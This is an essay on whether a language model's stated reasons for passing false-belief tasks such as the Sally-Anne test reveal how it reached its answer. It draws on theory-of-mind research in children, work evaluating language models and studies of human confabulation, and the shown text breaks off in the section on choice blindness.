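# Whether a language model's written justification reveals how it predicted another agent's false belief

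## False-belief tests and what a written justification could show

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others and use them to predict or explain what they do. Psychologists have argued since the late 1970s over who has it and from what age. Their best-known test is the false-belief task, which presents a story about a character with a mistaken belief and then asks what the character believes or will do. More recently, researchers have given these tests to large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The better models usually answer correctly. They can also give a reason, often the same one a psychologist would give, but that reason may not describe how the model arrived at its answer.

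### The Sally story and its variants

Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for the marble?

In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children are asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there. Children tend to get this right from about the age of four, while younger ones tend to say "the box". Psychologists call this an unexpected-transfer task. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the first one in 1983, with a puppet named Maxi and some chocolate. Two years later, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it into the version with Sally and Anne.

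Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, trace the reasoning for testing a false belief to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others. If Anne had left the marble alone, an observer who knew only that it was in the basket could predict that Sally would look there, without considering what Sally believes. Once Anne has moved the marble, a prediction based on its real location is wrong. Bloom and German also note that the child has to follow two characters, remember both hiding places, understand that the question is where Sally *will* look rather than where she should, and recognize that Sally could not have seen the switch. The usual justification, "she did not see it moved", refers to the last of these.

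In the other common form, the unexpected-contents task, a character finds a container whose contents are not what one would expect. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) uses a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag and reads the label but does not look inside, so Sam should expect chocolate. Kosinski tested eleven language models on 40 newly written tasks, 20 of each form, by having them complete sentences. One completion showed whether the model followed the facts (what Sam sees on opening the bag), and another showed what it predicted Sam would believe (what Sam tells a friend is in the bag).

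A model could get all the false-belief stories right by assuming that the character is always wrong. Kosinski therefore added true-belief controls, matched stories in which the character's belief is correct. There are three for the transfer task. If adapted to Sally's story, Sally would watch the move in the first, Anne would put the marble back where it was in the second, and Anne would tell Sally about the move in the third. The table compares the right answers with the answers two crude rules would give. Under the rule "absent character, old location", the answer is the object's old location if the character was out of the room when it moved, and its current location otherwise.

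| What happens | Where Sally will look | "The character is always wrong" | "Absent character, old location" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne moves the marble while Sally is away | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Sally watches the move, then leaves and returns | Box | Basket | Box |
| Anne takes the marble out while Sally is away, then puts it back | Basket | Box | Basket |
| Anne moves the marble while Sally is away, then tells her, and Sally believes it | Box | Basket | Basket |

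All three columns match for the original story. The controls immediately rule out "always wrong", but they don't rule out "absent character, old location" until the version in which somebody tells Sally what happened.

The controls made a large difference to the older models' scores. GPT-3-davinci-003, released by OpenAI in November 2022, solved 60% of the tasks before Kosinski added the controls and 20% afterwards. ChatGPT-4, in its June 2023 version, solved 75% of the full set. Some of the older model's drop may be due to a shortcut, meaning a rule that gives correct answers on a set of stories for reasons unrelated to the character's evidence. But unreliability could also account for a good part of the drop, because the scoring was strict. To solve one task, a model had to complete 16 sentences correctly, across the false-belief story, its three controls and reversed versions of all four.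 A model that got each sentence right 90% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get all 16 right only about 19% of the time.

### Two routes to "the basket"

Reasons-based tracking means predicting an agent's belief by representing what the agent saw, was told or could infer, and what follows from that evidence. For Sally, the reasoning is roughly that she saw the marble go into the basket, was elsewhere when Anne moved it and hasn't been told, so she still thinks it is in the basket. Predictive tracking means predicting a belief from any regularity that gives the right answer, without representing the agent's evidence. An example is the rule "if a character was absent when an object was moved, answer with the old location", which doesn't refer to seeing, telling or believing but always gives the right answer on the original Sally story.

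Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, draw a similar distinction between matching people's answers and matching the computation people use to reach them. They argue that much of the disagreement about whether language models have a theory of mind arises because some researchers focus on the answers and others on the computation. They illustrate this with the mirror test, which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead passes by touching its own forehead instead of the reflection. An engineer could build a robot with a single instruction to raise an arm to its forehead whenever a red dot is in view. The robot would pass, but that wouldn't show that it recognises itself or that children pass in the same way.

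The regularity can also be subtler. In another of their examples, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens. Swapping the two rooms would reveal this. A general bias can also produce correct answers. Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, found that Meta's LLaMA2 models beat their human participants at recognising faux pas. Follow-up tests suggested that this superiority was illusory and possibly came from a bias towards attributing ignorance. A model with that bias will do well wherever ignorance is the right answer.

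The line between the two kinds of tracking is hard to draw. The rule that failed in the last row of the table passes every row if we add "unless someone told her". It needs another clause if Sally watches through a window, and another if Anne lies to her on the telephone. A rule with enough such clauses starts to look like a representation of Sally's evidence, and it is hard to say which clause made the difference. Philosophers have met the same difficulty with infants and apes. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997, revised 2025), mindreading requires representing attitudes such as belief, representing their contents, and appreciating how the attitudes fit together. Each requirement can be weaker or stronger. Some theorists credit animals and infants with a "minimal" theory of mind, which uses concepts weaker than belief.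 Daniel Hutto has proposed that young children may track other people's mental states without being able to ascribe them at all.

So the distinction may well be one of degree, but it is still useful. We can sensibly ask how much of Sally's evidence the prediction depends on, even if nobody can say exactly where predictive tracking ends.

### Why Sally will look there, and why the model said so

Suppose the model adds, "because she did not see Anne move it". This is a justification, the text that a person or model gives to support a prediction. A reader can take it as the answer to either of two questions.

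The statement that Sally did not see the move could be an explanation of why she will look in the basket. Read this way, it is about Sally, and anyone can check it against the story. She was out of the room, so it is true. The statement could also be an explanation of why the model predicted the basket, which would make it a claim about the model's computation that the story can't confirm. If the model used the rule "absent character, old location", its prediction did not depend on how missing the move shaped Sally's belief, even though it would still be true that she missed it.

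Hu and colleagues imagine a machine that multiplies by looking up each pair of numbers in a stored table. Suppose the machine also printed a justification after each answer, such as "because seven eights make fifty-six, as repeated addition confirms". The justification would be correct mathematics but a false account of how the machine got its answer, since it looked the answer up and did no addition.

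Researchers who study explanations call one plausible if it sounds right to a reader, and faithful if it correctly describes what the answer depended on. An explanation can have either quality without the other. If a model relied on a shortcut and wrote "in stories like this the one who leaves the room usually gets it wrong", its explanation would be faithful, but a marker looking for theory of mind would probably give it a low score. The same model would get full marks for a polished sentence about what Sally saw, even though that sentence would misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

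Theory theory, an influential view in philosophy, holds that everyday understanding of other minds works like a scientific theory. Its defenders usually assume that prediction and explanation are symmetrical, meaning that the mental states that explain Sally's search are the same ones needed to predict it. If this were true of every predictor, a good explanation of Sally's search would come close to describing the predictor's own reasoning. Other philosophers reject the symmetry even for people, and there is less reason to assume it for a language model.

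### Reasons written before the answer and after it

A language model generates text in order, with each piece depending on what came earlier, so a justification written after an answer such as "the basket" cannot have helped produce that answer. If the model reached the answer by other means and then wrote a reason to fit it, the justification is a post hoc explanation. Such an explanation might still be accurate, since whatever led to the answer may also be available when the model writes the reason, but the order of the text does not guarantee that it is.

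Kosinski uses this kind of text as evidence. In one story, a cat takes the place of the marble, and John is the one who leaves. ChatGPT-4 was asked only to complete a sentence about where the cat jumps out. It gave the correct container, the box, and then described John's surprise, since he had expected the cat to be in the basket. Kosinski takes this as a sign that the model ascribes false beliefs without prompting. It is some evidence of that, because nobody had asked about John's belief. However, the remark came after the word "box", and Kosinski obtained the model's prediction of where John would look in a separate run, after a reset. The passage shows that the model can write sensibly about what John believes, but it doesn't show how the model predicted where he would look.

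Unlike a justification written after the answer, chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, can affect that answer. One experiment gives reason for caution about assuming that it does. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of the open model Qwen2.5 in two ways. One method required the models to write out reasoning before answering and rewarded them for using the required format and answering correctly, but not for the quality of the reasoning. The other trained them on the correct answers alone. On Hi-ToM, a set of object-moving stories with questions as complex as "where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?", one version of the largest model scored 84.5% when trained to reason first and 86.5% when trained on answers alone.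 The smallest model scored 70.8% and 81%, respectively.

During training, the responses of one small model that had to write out its reasoning became 88% shorter, while its accuracy on Hi-ToM roughly doubled, from 41% to 79%. Evidently a model can get these questions right with little or no written reasoning. Lu and colleagues suspect that such models exploit patterns in the way the stories were generated, though they allow that the models may have gained reasoning skills in earlier training, which learning from answers then activated. A model that writes nothing down might still be representing who saw what. But given these results, a correct answer after writing out Sally's perspective is weaker evidence that the model needed the writing.

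### The same sentence by either route

Language models learn from text written by people, who often explain one another's mistakes by saying what somebody did not see or had not heard. Kosinski argues that a system that has to predict such text would benefit from a theory of mind and might develop one. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue that a model might instead pass the tests by recognising patterns in the training text and the human feedback used to refine it, since both come from people who have a theory of mind. They ask for tests with radically different patterns, not just new names and objects.

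Their worry about answers applies with more force to justifications. An answer has to change when the story does, but the standard reason, "she did not see it moved", fits every ordinary unexpected-transfer story. A model can learn that such sentences follow such stories, whether or not anything like that reason helped produce its prediction. The reason may still be true of the model, since learning from patterns in language could itself produce a system that tracks what Sally saw. But we would expect the same sentence from a model that doesn't track this.

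A little probability makes the point exact. A piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another only so far as it is more likely on the one than on the other:

odds after reading the reason = odds before × (chance of the reason if the model tracks evidence ÷ chance of the reason if it uses a shortcut)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model that tracks Sally's evidence would write the standard reason 95% of the time, and a model that uses a shortcut would write it 90% of the time. A reader who initially thought the two equally likely would, after seeing that reason, be 51% confident that the model tracks evidence. If shortcut models wrote it only 10% of the time, the reader would be about 90% confident. The reader's confidence therefore depends heavily on how often shortcut models write the standard reason, and reading the justification more closely doesn't reveal that rate.

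### What would count as revealing the route

If "She did not see it moved" describes how the model made its prediction, then certain changes to the story should change the prediction and others should not. If Sally watches the move, the prediction should switch to the box. If the characters are renamed or the basket becomes a drawer, only the wording of the prediction should change. If Anne tells Sally about the move, the prediction should also switch to the box. The standard reason is therefore incomplete even when it is faithful, because it leaves out that nobody told her. Controlled changes like these are called counterfactual edits.

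Kosinski revealed the popcorn story to ChatGPT-4 one sentence at a time. The model began to favour "chocolate" as Sam's belief when the false label appeared, and became certain after reading that Sam does not look inside. A model that tracks Sam's evidence should shift at those points, but so should one that has learned to treat "doesn't look inside" as a cue to answer with the label.

Editing the story tests what the answer depends on. The justification reveals how the model reached that answer only if it changes when the method changes. If Sally watches the marble being moved and the model still writes that she did not see it, the sentence is a stock phrase. If the model writes its reasoning before its answer, altering the reasoning should alter the answer. If some state inside the model represents what Sally saw, changing that state should change both the prediction and the stated reason.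 The most direct check would compare two models that both answer "the basket", one of them known to rely on the rule that an absent character will look in the old location. If both wrote that Sally did not see the marble moved, a reader could not tell from that sentence which model had written it.

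## Whether explaining a belief takes more than predicting it

Since the 1980s, psychologists have asked children why characters like Sally look in the wrong place, partly to learn how the children think about belief. How much the children's answers can reveal depends on how closely explaining is connected to predicting. If both use the same ability, a child who predicts that Sally will look in the basket also has the ability to explain why. If they use separate abilities, a child or a language model may predict by one method and explain by another.

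### One ability or two

The philosopher Kristin Andrews, in *Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012), traces the first view, the symmetry thesis, to Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. They argued in 1948 that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and earlier conditions, and that the same deduction made before the event is a prediction. Theory theorists usually assume that this symmetry holds for Sally's search, and the psychologists Elizabeth Robinson and Peter Mitchell describe explanations as "backward predictions".

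Simulation theory, the main rival to theory theory, holds that we predict what others will do by imagining ourselves in their position. It usually keeps the symmetry between explaining and predicting. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests that we explain an action by trying out different sets of beliefs and desires in imagination until one produces that action.

Andrews rejects the thesis because each ability can occur without the other. Sailors predicted the tides from the phases of the moon long before Newton explained the connection. A customer who asks a bank teller for $100 expects to get it because that is what usually happens, much as someone using a cash machine does, and need not consider what the teller believes. Explanation can also succeed where prediction would have failed. If Brenda leaves her husband of twenty years after discovering an affair, the affair explains why she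 left. But a friend who knew about the affair would have been unwise to predict a divorce, since the couple might have worked things out.

Andrews suggests that four-year-olds may pass the false-belief task the way the bank customer predicts the teller. They may have noticed that people look for things where they left them. A child could then predict that Sally will look in the basket, where she left the marble, without thinking about her beliefs. *Knowing mental states*, an earlier paper by Andrews, claims more generally that people mostly predict one another by this kind of induction but do not explain one another in those terms.

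The examples don't establish quite that much. Goldman accepts that people use such rules, but thinks they can build these rules from earlier predictions that did involve beliefs. And Brenda's divorce shows only that the same facts can support a good explanation and a poor prediction, which could happen even if both came from a single theory of mind. After the divorce, we know the outcome and only have to find its most likely cause.

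### Two models of Sally's search

Goodman, Baker and colleagues (2006), in *Intuitive Theories of Mind*, built two small models that each use one set of assumptions both to predict and to explain. Each is a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of what influences what, with probabilities for each influence. In the "copy theorist" model, beliefs always match the world, while in the "perspective theorist" model, they depend on what a person has seen and so can be false. The paper uses the usual story about Sally, with a toy in place of the marble.

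The models agree about action. If Sally wants the toy, she goes where she believes it is. If she wants something else, which has a small probability ε, she is equally likely to go to either place. They disagree about belief. For the copy theorist, Sally believes the toy is in the box simply because it is there. For the perspective theorist, she missed the move and so still believes it is in the basket, unless she has changed her mind for some reason outside the story. That has a probability γ, which covers anything from a helpful sister to extrasensory perception. The chance that Sally goes to the basket is therefore:

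copy theorist: ε/2

perspective theorist: (1 − ε)(1 − γ) + ε/2

Goodman and colleagues gave ε and γ ranges of plausible values, with averages of 1/11 for ε and 1/6 for γ. At those averages, the copy theorist gives the basket a probability of about 5%, and the perspective theorist gives it about 80%.

To explain what Sally did, we take her action as given, infer which hidden states most probably led to it, and report whichever part is surprising. If she goes to the basket, the copy theorist can only conclude that she wanted something other than the toy, such as the basket itself. The perspective theorist is about 94% confident that she wants the toy and thinks it is in the basket. Goodman and colleagues call it the "psychic" outcome if she instead goes straight to the box, although she didn't see the move. The copy theorist expected this. The perspective theorist thinks it about 77% likely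 that Sally wanted the toy and somehow believed it was in the box, and 23% likely that she wanted something else.

In these models, prediction and explanation come from the same theory, as the symmetry thesis requires. Explaining an action still takes more than predicting it, because the theory has to include a hidden cause that could have produced the action. We could add a third model consisting only of Andrews's rule that people look where they left things. It would predict the ordinary search about as well as the perspective theorist does, but it couldn't report a belief because the rule doesn't include one. The psychic outcome would be a good test of such a model, because the usual reason would no longer fit and the model would need a new one.

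Goodman and colleagues showed both outcomes to 49 three- and four-year-olds at a museum, using a picture book for each. The children predicted where the character would look, saw what the character did, and then explained it. Of the 45 who passed a memory check, 20 predicted like perspective theorists in both books, 15 predicted like copy theorists in both, and 10 changed. All 10 changed from the copy theorist's prediction to the perspective theorist's, and only after an outcome that had surprised them. The models imply this pattern, because a surprise is stronger evidence against the copy theorist model, which gave Sally's actual choice a 5% chance, than against the perspective theorist model, which gave the psychic outcome a 20% chance.

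The explanations also differed in the expected way. The copy predictors appealed more to desire ("well, that's where she wants to look"), and the perspective predictors appealed more to belief or to what the character had seen or heard ("I think he heard his sister going over there"). The most informative explanations were rare. When the outcome was surprising, 3 of the 20 perspective predictors invented another way for the character to find out, and 2 of the 15 copy predictors invented another desire. The ten children who changed their predictions gave explanations much like those of the copy predictors. This may mean that predictions can change before explanations do, but the evidence is weak because there were only ten such children and each had made just one prediction of each kind.

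Children have some reason to be slow to give up the copy theory, since it is simpler and people usually do know where their things are. Goodman and colleagues cite a study by Jennifer Amsterlaw and Henry Wellman (2006), which closely followed children through this change, as evidence that children do not grasp false belief as soon as they meet a case of it.

### Belief as a perspective on reasons

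The psychologist Josef Perner and the philosopher Johannes Roessler have a different view of what an explanation of Sally's search has to contain. *Pro-social cognition*, a 2015 paper on their approach, sets out three ways to explain why Max is taking an umbrella. The first is that he is taking it in order to stay dry. The second is that he wants to stay dry and believes that an umbrella will help. The third is that getting wet is unpleasant and an umbrella is a good way to prevent it. This last explanation mentions no state of mind, only facts that would make an umbrella a sensible choice for anybody.

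Perner and Roessler call this way of understanding action teleology. It is enough for most everyday purposes, but it gives the wrong answer about Sally. The marble is in the box, so she has reason to look there. To get the right answer, a child has to work out what Sally would have reason to do if the marble were still in the basket, as it is from her perspective. *The practical other* (2018), which defends the account, calls this "teleology-in-perspective". It compares children's answers to false-belief questions with their answers to matching counterfactual questions about what would have happened if something had been different. On this account, Sally's belief explains her search because it shows which facts, as she sees them, gave her a reason to search where she did.

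Justifications can be hard to score. "Because she put it there" states a fact and mentions no belief. Yet it may be a complete explanation if the child understands that this fact still gives Sally a reason to look in the basket. A child who is only remembering the story could say the same thing.

### How early children can explain a mistaken search

Andrews collects the reasons some psychologists expected children to explain actions based on false beliefs before they could predict them. A child asked to explain a character's search has already been told where the character went, so is less tempted to answer with the object's real location. Seeing a character act against her own wishes also gives the child a clue that the character is mistaken.

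Karen Bartsch and Henry Wellman's 1989 results fit this expectation. They told three-year-olds that Jane was looking for her kitten under a piano, but the kitten was under a chair. As Atance and O'Neill recount in *Acting and Planning on the Basis of a False Belief* (2004), 65% of the children gave at least one explanation that referred to a false belief, such as "She thinks it's under the piano". A year later, Louis Moses and John Flavell told three-year-olds about a character with a hurt hand who looks in a Band-Aid box and finds a toy car. Only 3% of the explanations mentioned a false belief. The first figure is a percentage of children and the second is a percentage of explanations, but that difference is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

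Heinz Wimmer and Heinz Mayringer (1998) told children about Ann, who hides her book in a cloakroom cupboard. Her teacher moves it to the playroom, and Ann goes back to the cloakroom to get it. Fewer than a third of children aged 3½ to 4½ could explain why, and Wimmer and Mayringer concluded that explanation does not develop before prediction. The low rate wasn't due to strict marking. *Children struggle beyond preschool-age in a continuous version of the ambiguous figures task*, a later study that used their scoring rule, accepted "she thought the teddy was in there" as well as bare facts such as "she had put it in the red box".

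Bartsch replied that a young child might work out what the character knows and still be unable to put it into a sentence. In a later study, Bartsch, Campbell and colleagues (2007) asked each child the question three times, so that a child who first mentioned what the character wanted could go on to mention what the character believed. Even so, only 60% of children aged 3½ to 7 gave a false-belief explanation in at least one of two stories. If Bartsch is right about the difficulty of finding words, we can infer little about what a child has understood from a missing reason, but it doesn't follow that we can infer a lot from a good one.

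Atance and O'Neill's experiments show that a child who knows about a belief can easily leave it out of an explanation. In the first experiment, 63 three-year-olds saw a crayon box, said that it contained crayons, and went to get paper to draw on. The box turned out to contain candles. The researchers then asked the children what they had first thought was inside and why they had fetched the paper. A second trial used a cup and a juice box full of sand.

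When the children remembered their earlier belief, 65% of their explanations were acceptable, compared with 19% when they did not. But "for drawing" counted as acceptable, and out of 60 explanations from children who had just stated the belief correctly, only six mentioned it. When the children misremembered, 16% of their explanations cited what was really in the box, as in "Because there was sand in there". That can't have been why a child fetched a cup, since the child didn't yet know about the sand. (Adults also misreport their own reasons, though usually less obviously.)

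### A rule about seeing

Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues, in *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind* (2021), argue that most children who pass false-belief tasks at four or five do not yet understand belief. They propose that these children use perceptual access reasoning, which has two rules:

1. People who can see something know about it, and people who can't see it don't know.
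2. People who know act correctly, and people who don't know act incorrectly.

On this theory, the child reasons that Sally can't see the marble when she comes back, so she doesn't know where it is and will get it wrong. The only wrong place is the basket, so the child picks it by elimination. The child doesn't suppose that Sally remembers putting the marble there, or that she remembers anything once she has lost sight of the scene. If Sally watches Anne move the marble, goes out and comes back, she again can't see it, so the child again answers "basket", this time incorrectly.

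The table compares this rule with the others discussed so far. The "real location" column is the copy theorist's answer.

| What happens | Belief | Real location | Where she left it | Access rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne moves the marble while Sally is away | Basket | Box | Basket | Basket |
| Sally watches the move and stays | Box | Box | Basket | Box |
| Sally watches the move, leaves and returns | Box | Box | Basket | Basket |
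| Anne moves the marble while Sally is away, then puts it back | Basket | Basket | Basket | Box |
| Anne moves the marble while Sally is away, and there is also an empty drawer | Basket | Box | Basket | Basket or drawer |

Children who pass the first story seldom fail the second, unless the experimenter asks where Sally will look "first". They often fail the third. Only the last column matches this pattern.

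The evidence from stories with a third container is less clear. Pesch, Semenov and Carlson (2020), in *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, cite earlier work in which 65% of five-year-olds failed such a task and 36% failed the standard one. But they also cite a replication in which children did well on both versions, perhaps because the researchers asked an open-ended question instead of three yes-or-no ones. In their own study, 85 four- and five-year-olds did worse on the stories with extra options, and on true-belief stories, than on the standard task. Scores on one of the three-option tasks were related to the children's working memory, so the extra option may just be giving them more to keep in mind.

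Justifications looked like a way to tell whether children were using the access rule. In two studies from 1994, most of the 3½- to 4½-year-olds who passed a false-belief task also gave a reason the researchers accepted, usually "Because that's where he put it". Fabricius and colleagues wanted to know whether children would say the same about a character who knew the object had been moved, so they told two stories to 45 children with an average age of about 5½. In one, Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and is outside when his mother moves it. In the other, Sarah puts a toy away and her father says, "Watch, Sarah. I'm moving your toy." She thanks him, goes out to play and comes back. The children said where each character thought the object was, and why.

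More children were right about Maxi's false belief (69%) than about Sarah's true belief (44%). Of the 31 children who were right about Maxi, 26 said it was because he had put the chocolate there. But 16 of those 26 went on to say that Sarah thought her toy was in the first cupboard because she had put it there. Fabricius and colleagues argue that these words can't refer to a false belief in Maxi's case, since the children used the same words about Sarah, who had no false belief. They conclude that the children meant only that the first cupboard was the wrong place.

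I don't think the inference is that secure. A child who thinks Sarah believes the toy is in the first cupboard would naturally add that she put it there. The justification would then mean the same in both stories, and the child's mistake would be about what Sarah believes. Fabricius and colleagues looked for signs of this, such as "She forgot", and found them in only 3 of the 23 children who were right about Maxi and wrong about Sarah. However, these children seldom mentioned mental states. Only 2 of the 31 who were right about Maxi did so when explaining his belief.

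A second study asked for explanations without first asking for predictions. The participants were 46 children, in groups with average ages of 5 and about 6½, and 14 adults. The researchers showed them a character walking towards an empty cupboard and asked three times why she was going there. In the false-belief story, the character had seen her mother put the chocolate there. In the no-belief story, she had left before anyone put the toy anywhere, so she had no particular reason to choose that cupboard. Another pair of stories used boxes with unexpected contents.

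In at least one false-belief story, 70% of the younger children, 78% of the older children and all the adults gave what previous researchers would have scored as a false-belief explanation. Wimmer and Mayringer had found similar rates at these ages. But 57%, 74% and 64% of these groups, respectively, also gave one in at least one no-belief story. On average, only 18% of children and 57% of adults gave these explanations only for the character who had a false belief. Adults do understand belief, so the method evidently fails to detect much of people's understanding. Fabricius and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using explanations alone to decide who reasons about beliefs. One problem is that "thinks" can also mean "guesses".

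### Why children go wrong about Sarah

The rival view is that the question about Sarah is confusing because it is so easy. We don't usually ask what somebody thinks unless they might be mistaken, so a four-year-old who has begun to understand mistakes may suspect a trick and look for a way Sarah could be wrong. Earlier experiments support this view, because children had no trouble when the task had no spoken question or when the experimenter announced "a baby question".

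*Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) tested the two accounts against each other with 165 children aged 4 to 7. In the videos, a cat sees a flower go into one box and later sees it go into another. Some versions encouraged the access rule. In these, the cat left and returned after the move, the experimenter didn't remind the children what it had seen, and the question was where it would look "first". Separately, some versions made the question less trivial by adding a cow that had missed the move and asking about both animals.

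Among the 117 children who had passed a standard false-belief task, only 20% of answers about the cat were right when the story encouraged the access rule and had no cow. Children did better than chance in the other three conditions. The two accounts' predictions differ most in the condition with the cow that also encouraged the access rule. Both animals have lost sight of the flower, so children using the rule should predict that both will go to the wrong box. Yet the children tended to get both animals right. Those who were right about one were also more likely to be right about the other, with a correlation of .62 on the first trial, whereas the access rule implies a negative correlation.

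This is good evidence against the access rule as a full account of what these children can do, but weaker evidence that they track beliefs. The rule "absent character, old location" also gives the right answer for both animals, since the cat was there for the move and the cow wasn't. But it would also have given the right answer about the cat alone, where the children failed, so explaining all the results with this rule would require a further assumption, such as that the question confused them.

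Fabricius responded in 2026, and Rakoczy and Schidelko replied in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (2026). They say Fabricius reanalysed the data from the crucial condition and found that 4½-year-olds did no better than chance, while 7½-year-olds did well. The good average could therefore have come from older children who had already learned to reason about belief. Rakoczy and Schidelko object that the reanalysis includes children who had failed the standard false-belief task, although the dispute is about children who pass it. They report that among children who had passed, every age group got at least 75% right.

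Rakoczy and Schidelko looked at the right children, but there can't have been many of them. If the 165 children were spread evenly over four conditions and four years of age, each condition would have had about ten four-year-olds, before removing any who failed the first task. The researchers also acknowledge that they had not spelled out the logic of this comparison when they registered their plans, so it is exploratory. The results support their view that children can reason about beliefs from about age four, but don't rule out a compromise they also suggest, in which children have this ability but sometimes fall back on a simpler rule.

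### Which reasons distinguish a false belief

The experiments with the cat and the cow relied on answers. Justifications can add to this evidence, but some kinds add much more than others. The no-belief stories give a rough measure of how much. If people give a reason just as often for a character with no belief, that reason is weak evidence that they are thinking about a belief. The table gives the percentage of people who used each kind of explanation at least once in Fabricius and colleagues' two cupboard stories.

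| Explanation | Children, false belief | Children, no belief | Adults, false belief | Adults, no belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She thinks it's there" | 39% | 33% | 50% | 36% |
| "She didn't see it moved", or similar | 7% | 7% | 36% | 14% |
| "She saw Mom put it there", or "It was there before" | 15% | 7% | 93% | 7% |

The usual explanation for Sally's false belief, that she did not see the move, poorly distinguishes the false-belief story from the no-belief story because it is true in both. Children used it equally often in each. Adults used it somewhat more for the false belief, but only by five people to two. Missing the move explains why Sally hasn't changed her mind, but not why she thought of the basket in the first place. Thirteen of the 14 adults mentioned where the false belief came from, while only one gave that kind of explanation in the no-belief story.

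Fabricius and colleagues later built a scale that requires children to identify the source of a belief. A child sees a crayon box with a toy car inside and a candy box that once held a key but now holds candy. For each box, the child predicts what a newcomer will think is inside and explains why. To count as reasoning about belief, the child must get both predictions right and refer to the look of the box both times, as in "Because it's a candy box". At 4½, 36 of 161 children got both predictions right, but only 15 of them also gave both reasons. At 6, 89 of 144 got both predictions right, and 82 of them also gave both reasons.

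Of the 36 younger children who had passed, 21 failed when they also had to give reasons. Some of the 21 had probably guessed, since each question had only two possible answers. Others may have understood but, as Bartsch warned, been unable to explain their answers. Language models rarely have trouble giving reasons, but they can learn such reasons from human text, so a good reason from a model is weaker evidence of understanding than the same reason from a four-year-old.

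## How well people report the reasons for their own judgements

Adults, unlike four-year-olds, can usually give reasons for their judgements. To find out whether those reasons are right, psychologists change one thing that might affect a judgement, measure whether it does, and ask people what influenced them. The best-known of these experiments found large errors, and researchers now cite them as a warning about language models, which also give fluent reasons. Other experiments found that people can be quite accurate.

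### Stockings, detergent and a teacher's accent

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passersby looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

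In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first examples of various categories that came to mind. Learning "ocean-moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Eight such cues doubled the average frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students said the words had probably affected them. These reports bore little relation to the real effects. Nobody reported an influence on some of the target words, and for another word, the number of people who reported one was more than twice the number probably affected.

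The students' own reasons could still have been true. If a cue raises the share of people who give an answer from 10% to 20%, about half of those who give it would have done so anyway. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that something other than their cue may often have been the more important cause.

Other participants reversed cause and effect. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and who acted either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the cold version found the teacher's appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, while most who saw the warm version found them attractive. The coldness had evidently made the students dislike the accent, but they said the accent had made them like the teacher less.

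People also reported influences that did not exist. In a study of 152 students, some read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* with a description of a baby's messy crib, and others read it without. The description made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who read the description said it had increased the impact.

We can't estimate from these studies how often people are wrong about their reasons in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong. They admit that they were not very good at finding such situations. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did influence them.

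### Defending a choice one did not make

Group comparisons like these show that the reasons people give omit a cause, but they seldom show that a particular person's reason is false. Experiments on split-brain patients can show that a particular reason is false. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat epilepsy. Each half receives input from the opposite side of the visual field and mostly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left half controls speech.

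In the late 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken's claw, visible only to the left half of the brain, and a snowy scene, visible only to the right half. When they asked the patient to point to related pictures, the right hand chose a chicken and the left hand chose a shovel. The patient explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half of the brain, which produced this explanation, had not seen the snow. Gazzaniga called the system that produces such explanations the "interpreter". This is a clear case of confabulation, a sincere but false explanation of one's own actions, but it comes from a patient whose speech system had lost access to the real cause.

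Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to produce confabulation in people with intact brains. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participants why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph they had not chosen.

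Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. Even when they had unlimited time to choose and the faces were dissimilar, they noticed at most 27% immediately. The overall total was at most 26%, including cases where people said only afterwards that they had noticed something. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that the later interviews ruled out that people had noticed but been afraid to say so.

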